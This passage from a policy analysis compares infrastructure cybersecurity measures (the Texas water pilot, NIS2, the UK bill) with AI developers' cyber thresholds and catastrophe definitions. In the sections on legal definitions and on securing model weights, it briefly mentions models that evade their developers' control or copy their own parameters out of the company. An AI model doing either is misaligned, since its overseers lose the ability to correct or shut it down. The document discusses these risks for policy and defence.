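The administration's main new programme for water is Project Watershed 250, a pilot in Texas. It launched on 31 August 2026 and gives poorly funded water utilities free cybersecurity and AI tools for six months (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). The EPA and CISA are the federal partners. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) describes the aim as defending the water systems that 31 million Texans depend on.

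In a White House pilot project in Texas, thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks, are providing services to help water utilities find weaknesses and strengthen their defences. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas*, describes the project as a stress test that could become a national model.

The pilot gives water utilities help with work that many have neither the money nor the staff to do. But a utility that learns of a fault may have to wait for a planned shutdown to repair it. Free tools also need staff to run them, and a utility that comes to rely on one may have to start paying for it or give it up. Texas and its partners could learn more by recording how many faults the utilities had repaired six months after the companies left, and comparing that number with the number at similar utilities that received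 no help.

The project's six months run until about the end of February 2027, so it has no final results yet. *OT cyber policy* (Messieh, 2024), an analysis for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that American policy on industrial systems concentrates on particular events and neglects the system as a whole. The project is a partial exception, because the White House had been planning it for months before the summer's attacks. But one pilot in one state does little to change the overall pattern, especially while the national agency is shrinking.

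### What the industry coalition wants

Companies that sell industrial security have asked for a larger programme. Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition in 2022, and it represents vendors more than the utilities that buy from them. Its November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, argues that keeping services running should become a central aim of American AI security policy. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI for defence, and resilience during disruption. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry.

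The coalition has a financial interest in more security spending. Its evidence also overlaps with evidence that might seem independent. The report cites the SANS figure of 15%, and *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, published by Claroty, confirms that Claroty, a founding member of the coalition, sponsored the survey. Two other founders, Forescout and Tenable, are providing services in Texas. The recommendations may still be right, but agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

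The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, quotes John Strand, owner of the firm Black Hills Information Security, who called everything in such reports good advice but said the industry had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Operators cannot easily replace many old systems, and cannot even isolate some of them without interrupting an essential service. The coalition does ask for protection for equipment that nobody can update and for money for poorer operators, so Strand's objection applies more strongly to rules that set a deadline without funding the work.

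In October, the coalition had asked for a narrower measure, a mandatory CISA directive for industrial systems that federal agencies own. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with computer-controlled power, water and ventilation, including laboratories and hospitals. The coalition pointed to the attacks on water systems, many of which had equipment that should not have been online and was not separated from other networks. The directive would not bind the utilities that were attacked, but it would make the government a more demanding customer, which might persuade manufacturers to improve the equipment they sell to everyone.

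### Duties in the European Union and Britain

The European Union has set binding duties across many industries. Its NIS2 directive covers the security of networks and computers, and its Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other hazards, such as sabotage, storms and epidemics. Member states had to write both into national law by October 2024. Many missed the deadline, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them over their delay on NIS2.

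The resilience directive gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies it covers. Once notified, a company has ten months to put protective measures in place, so some duties will not take effect until about the middle of 2027. In January 2026, the Commission proposed changes to NIS2 to make it simpler for companies to follow.

Britain's 2018 cybersecurity regulations, made when the country was still an EU member, cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend them. As introduced, the bill would add data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators consider critical. It would also shorten the deadline for a first report of a serious incident to 24 hours and raise the highest fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,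 whichever is greater.

| | NIS2 (EU) | Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | 2018 regulations (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard | Threats to networks and computers | Other hazards, such as sabotage and storms | Threats to networks and computers |
| Food | Factories and wholesalers | Large producers and wholesalers | Not covered |
| Car factories | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
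| First report of a serious incident | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | At least €10m or 2% of worldwide turnover | Each country decides | £17m |

The measures in the table do not cover the sectors where Britain has recently suffered its largest losses. Jaguar Land Rover, Marks and Spencer and Co-op all fell outside the 2018 regulations, and the bill as introduced does not add food or car manufacturing as sectors. Britain chose to list services whose failure would quickly endanger people, which is defensible but leaves out companies whose failure costs thousands of suppliers their income. European law has a similar but smaller gap. It covers food wholesalers but not shops as such, and the October attack in France disabled refrigeration in shops.

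The laws are better suited to attacks on single companies than to long national failures. Fines give companies a reason to repair known faults, and early reports let officials warn the next victim. But the duties apply to each company separately, and none requires an industry to hold enough stock for a national failure lasting weeks, like those in the worst Lloyd's scenarios.

### What AI companies restrict, and whom they help

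AI developers can act earlier than utilities by deciding who may use a model. The largest developers have written policies that set capability thresholds.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical", the higher level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws but still released it, so the company did not treat the rating as a permanent ban.

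Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for models that could enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure. In February 2025, the company changed the test to whether a model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The newer test fits the evidence from real attacks better, because AI has so far mostly saved attackers time and labour, but it is hard to apply without records of what an attack used to cost.

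Anthropic's October 2024 policy had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that does AI research, but none for cyberattacks. The company promised to study cyberattacks and to consider giving different users different levels of access. It limited access in this way in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing.

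These policies define a catastrophe differently, but their cyber thresholds above are all based on what a model can do, not on a sum of money such as the $10 billion that GovAI suggested. This lets developers test a model and infer the damage it could cause, without waiting for an attack to measure the damage directly.

Restricted access gives software companies some months to find and repair flaws in their products before open-weight models catch up. How much this helps infrastructure depends on which companies get access. Project Glasswing's launch partners were mostly technology and security companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorgan Chase. A water utility benefits when Microsoft repairs an operating system, provided the utility can install the repair, but any flaws will remain in controllers that nobody has examined.

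OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme gives people who prove their identity and defensive purpose fewer restrictions than ordinary users. This makes sense for a large electricity company with its own security team. Smaller utilities are more likely to need someone to use the model for them, which is closer to what the companies in Texas are providing. Sabin's list of those companies includes Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

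### How lawmakers define an AI catastrophe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, helps developers meet their duties under the AI Act for models with "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

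| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn in property damage, in one incident | No fixed number; large effects on the EU market, public safety or society that can spread widely |
| Cyberattack | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight | The model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
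| Loss of control | The model evades the control of its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help with the same kinds of weapons |
| Also listed | Acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them | Harmful manipulation of people |

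Both texts cover cyberattacks as well as loss of control, so developers that follow them must consider the risk to infrastructure and the risk of extinction together. The same duties to test models and report incidents apply to each, so legislators did not have to decide which danger was greater.

California's definition of a cyberattack covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people still made a few important decisions, and a lawyer could argue that this was meaningful oversight. The attackers who used AI in August to write scripts for industrial controllers would be even further from the definition. The European definition covers attacks that a model enables, so it includes human attackers who use AI as a tool, and most of the evidence concerns attackers of this kind.

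California's $1 billion threshold is low compared with the scenarios researchers have studied. At GovAI's rate of $143 per person-day, a week-long blackout affecting a million people would cause about $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 counts only property damage or loss, and a blackout mostly reduces output and sales. An attack as expensive as the one on Jaguar Land Rover might therefore not qualify. The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries could matter more in a long power cut.

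SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code sets its shortest deadline, two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company, and ten days for a death. The order of the European deadlines probably reflects urgency rather than a judgement that blackouts are worse than deaths, since control room staff need to know about a failing grid at once.

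### What the budgets can and cannot be compared with

Public spending on infrastructure security is much larger than identifiable public spending on keeping control of advanced AI. CISA's budget was about $3 billion in 2025. A separate American programme offered states and local governments $1 billion in cybersecurity grants over four years. Britain's AISI has received about £66 million a year, and in July 2025 it opened a £15 million (roughly $20 million) fund for AI alignment research.

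Although $3 billion is 150 times $20 million, the ratio is weak evidence of how governments rank the two dangers. CISA spends its money on protecting federal office networks as well as advising waterworks. AISI's budget covers cyberattack tests, some on simulated industrial systems, as well as work on loss of control. Research also costs much less than guarding thousands of networks every day, so spending would differ even if officials worried about both dangers equally.

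Private spending is even harder to divide. A utility that buys a spare pump may record it as maintenance, and an AI company may count a safety researcher's salary under product development. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, but credits are valued at what the company would have charged, which may be well above its cost. The companies in Texas are giving their tools away. No published accounts measure all of this in the same way, so nobody can calculate how much the world spends on defending infrastructure for each dollar it spends on preventing extinction.

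Budget figures show some shortages. In the SANS survey, 43% of respondents named money as the main obstacle to detecting more attacks, even though dedicated industrial monitoring had found more of the year's incidents than any other method. Such monitoring is a known product with measurable results. For extinction risk, it is harder to tell a lack of money from a lack of methods that researchers know will work.

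### Measures that serve more than one purpose

A government does not have to choose between the two rankings when one measure reduces several risks, as securing a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) does. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could use it against a power company as freely as an open-weight one. The same security would make it harder for an AI acting against its makers' wishes to copy itself elsewhere. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened the security of its weights because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or similar weapons, and this also added protection against the other two dangers.

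Incident reports are useful in a similar way. A utility can warn other utilities by reporting an attack, while an AI developer may report that a model evaded its controls without doing any damage. Regulators would need both kinds of report to notice a pattern. The reports help only if somebody reads and acts on them, which is harder for an agency that has lost a third of its staff.

Emergency plans for food and power work whatever causes the failure. They would help during a week-long regional blackout and might determine whether society recovered from a worldwide one. Britain's food department settled for a basic emergency plan, but it might have chosen a full one if it had also counted the value of that plan in much rarer disasters.

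The ratings below are based on how each measure works, because no study has measured its effect on all three outcomes. "Partly" means the measure helps only in some circumstances or at one step.

| Measure | Local disruption | National catastrophe | Extinction | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting exposed controllers | Yes | Partly, if most operators do it | No | Mainly one |
| Free security help for small utilities | Yes | No | No | One |
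| Spare parts, stock and practised manual operation | Yes | Yes, if they last for weeks | No | Two |
| Restricting access to the strongest cyber models | Yes, until open-weight models catch up | Partly | Partly, if it also limits other dangerous uses | Several |
| Securing model weights | Partly | Yes | Partly, against theft and escape | Several |
| Incident reporting by utilities and AI developers | Yes | Yes | Partly, as an early warning | Several |
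| Emergency food and power planning | Partly | Yes | Partly, by making recovery more likely | Several |
| Safeguards against AI-aided biological weapons | No | Yes | Partly | Two |
| Research on keeping control of advanced AI | Partly, where AI runs equipment | Partly | Yes, if it succeeds | Several, but mainly extinction |
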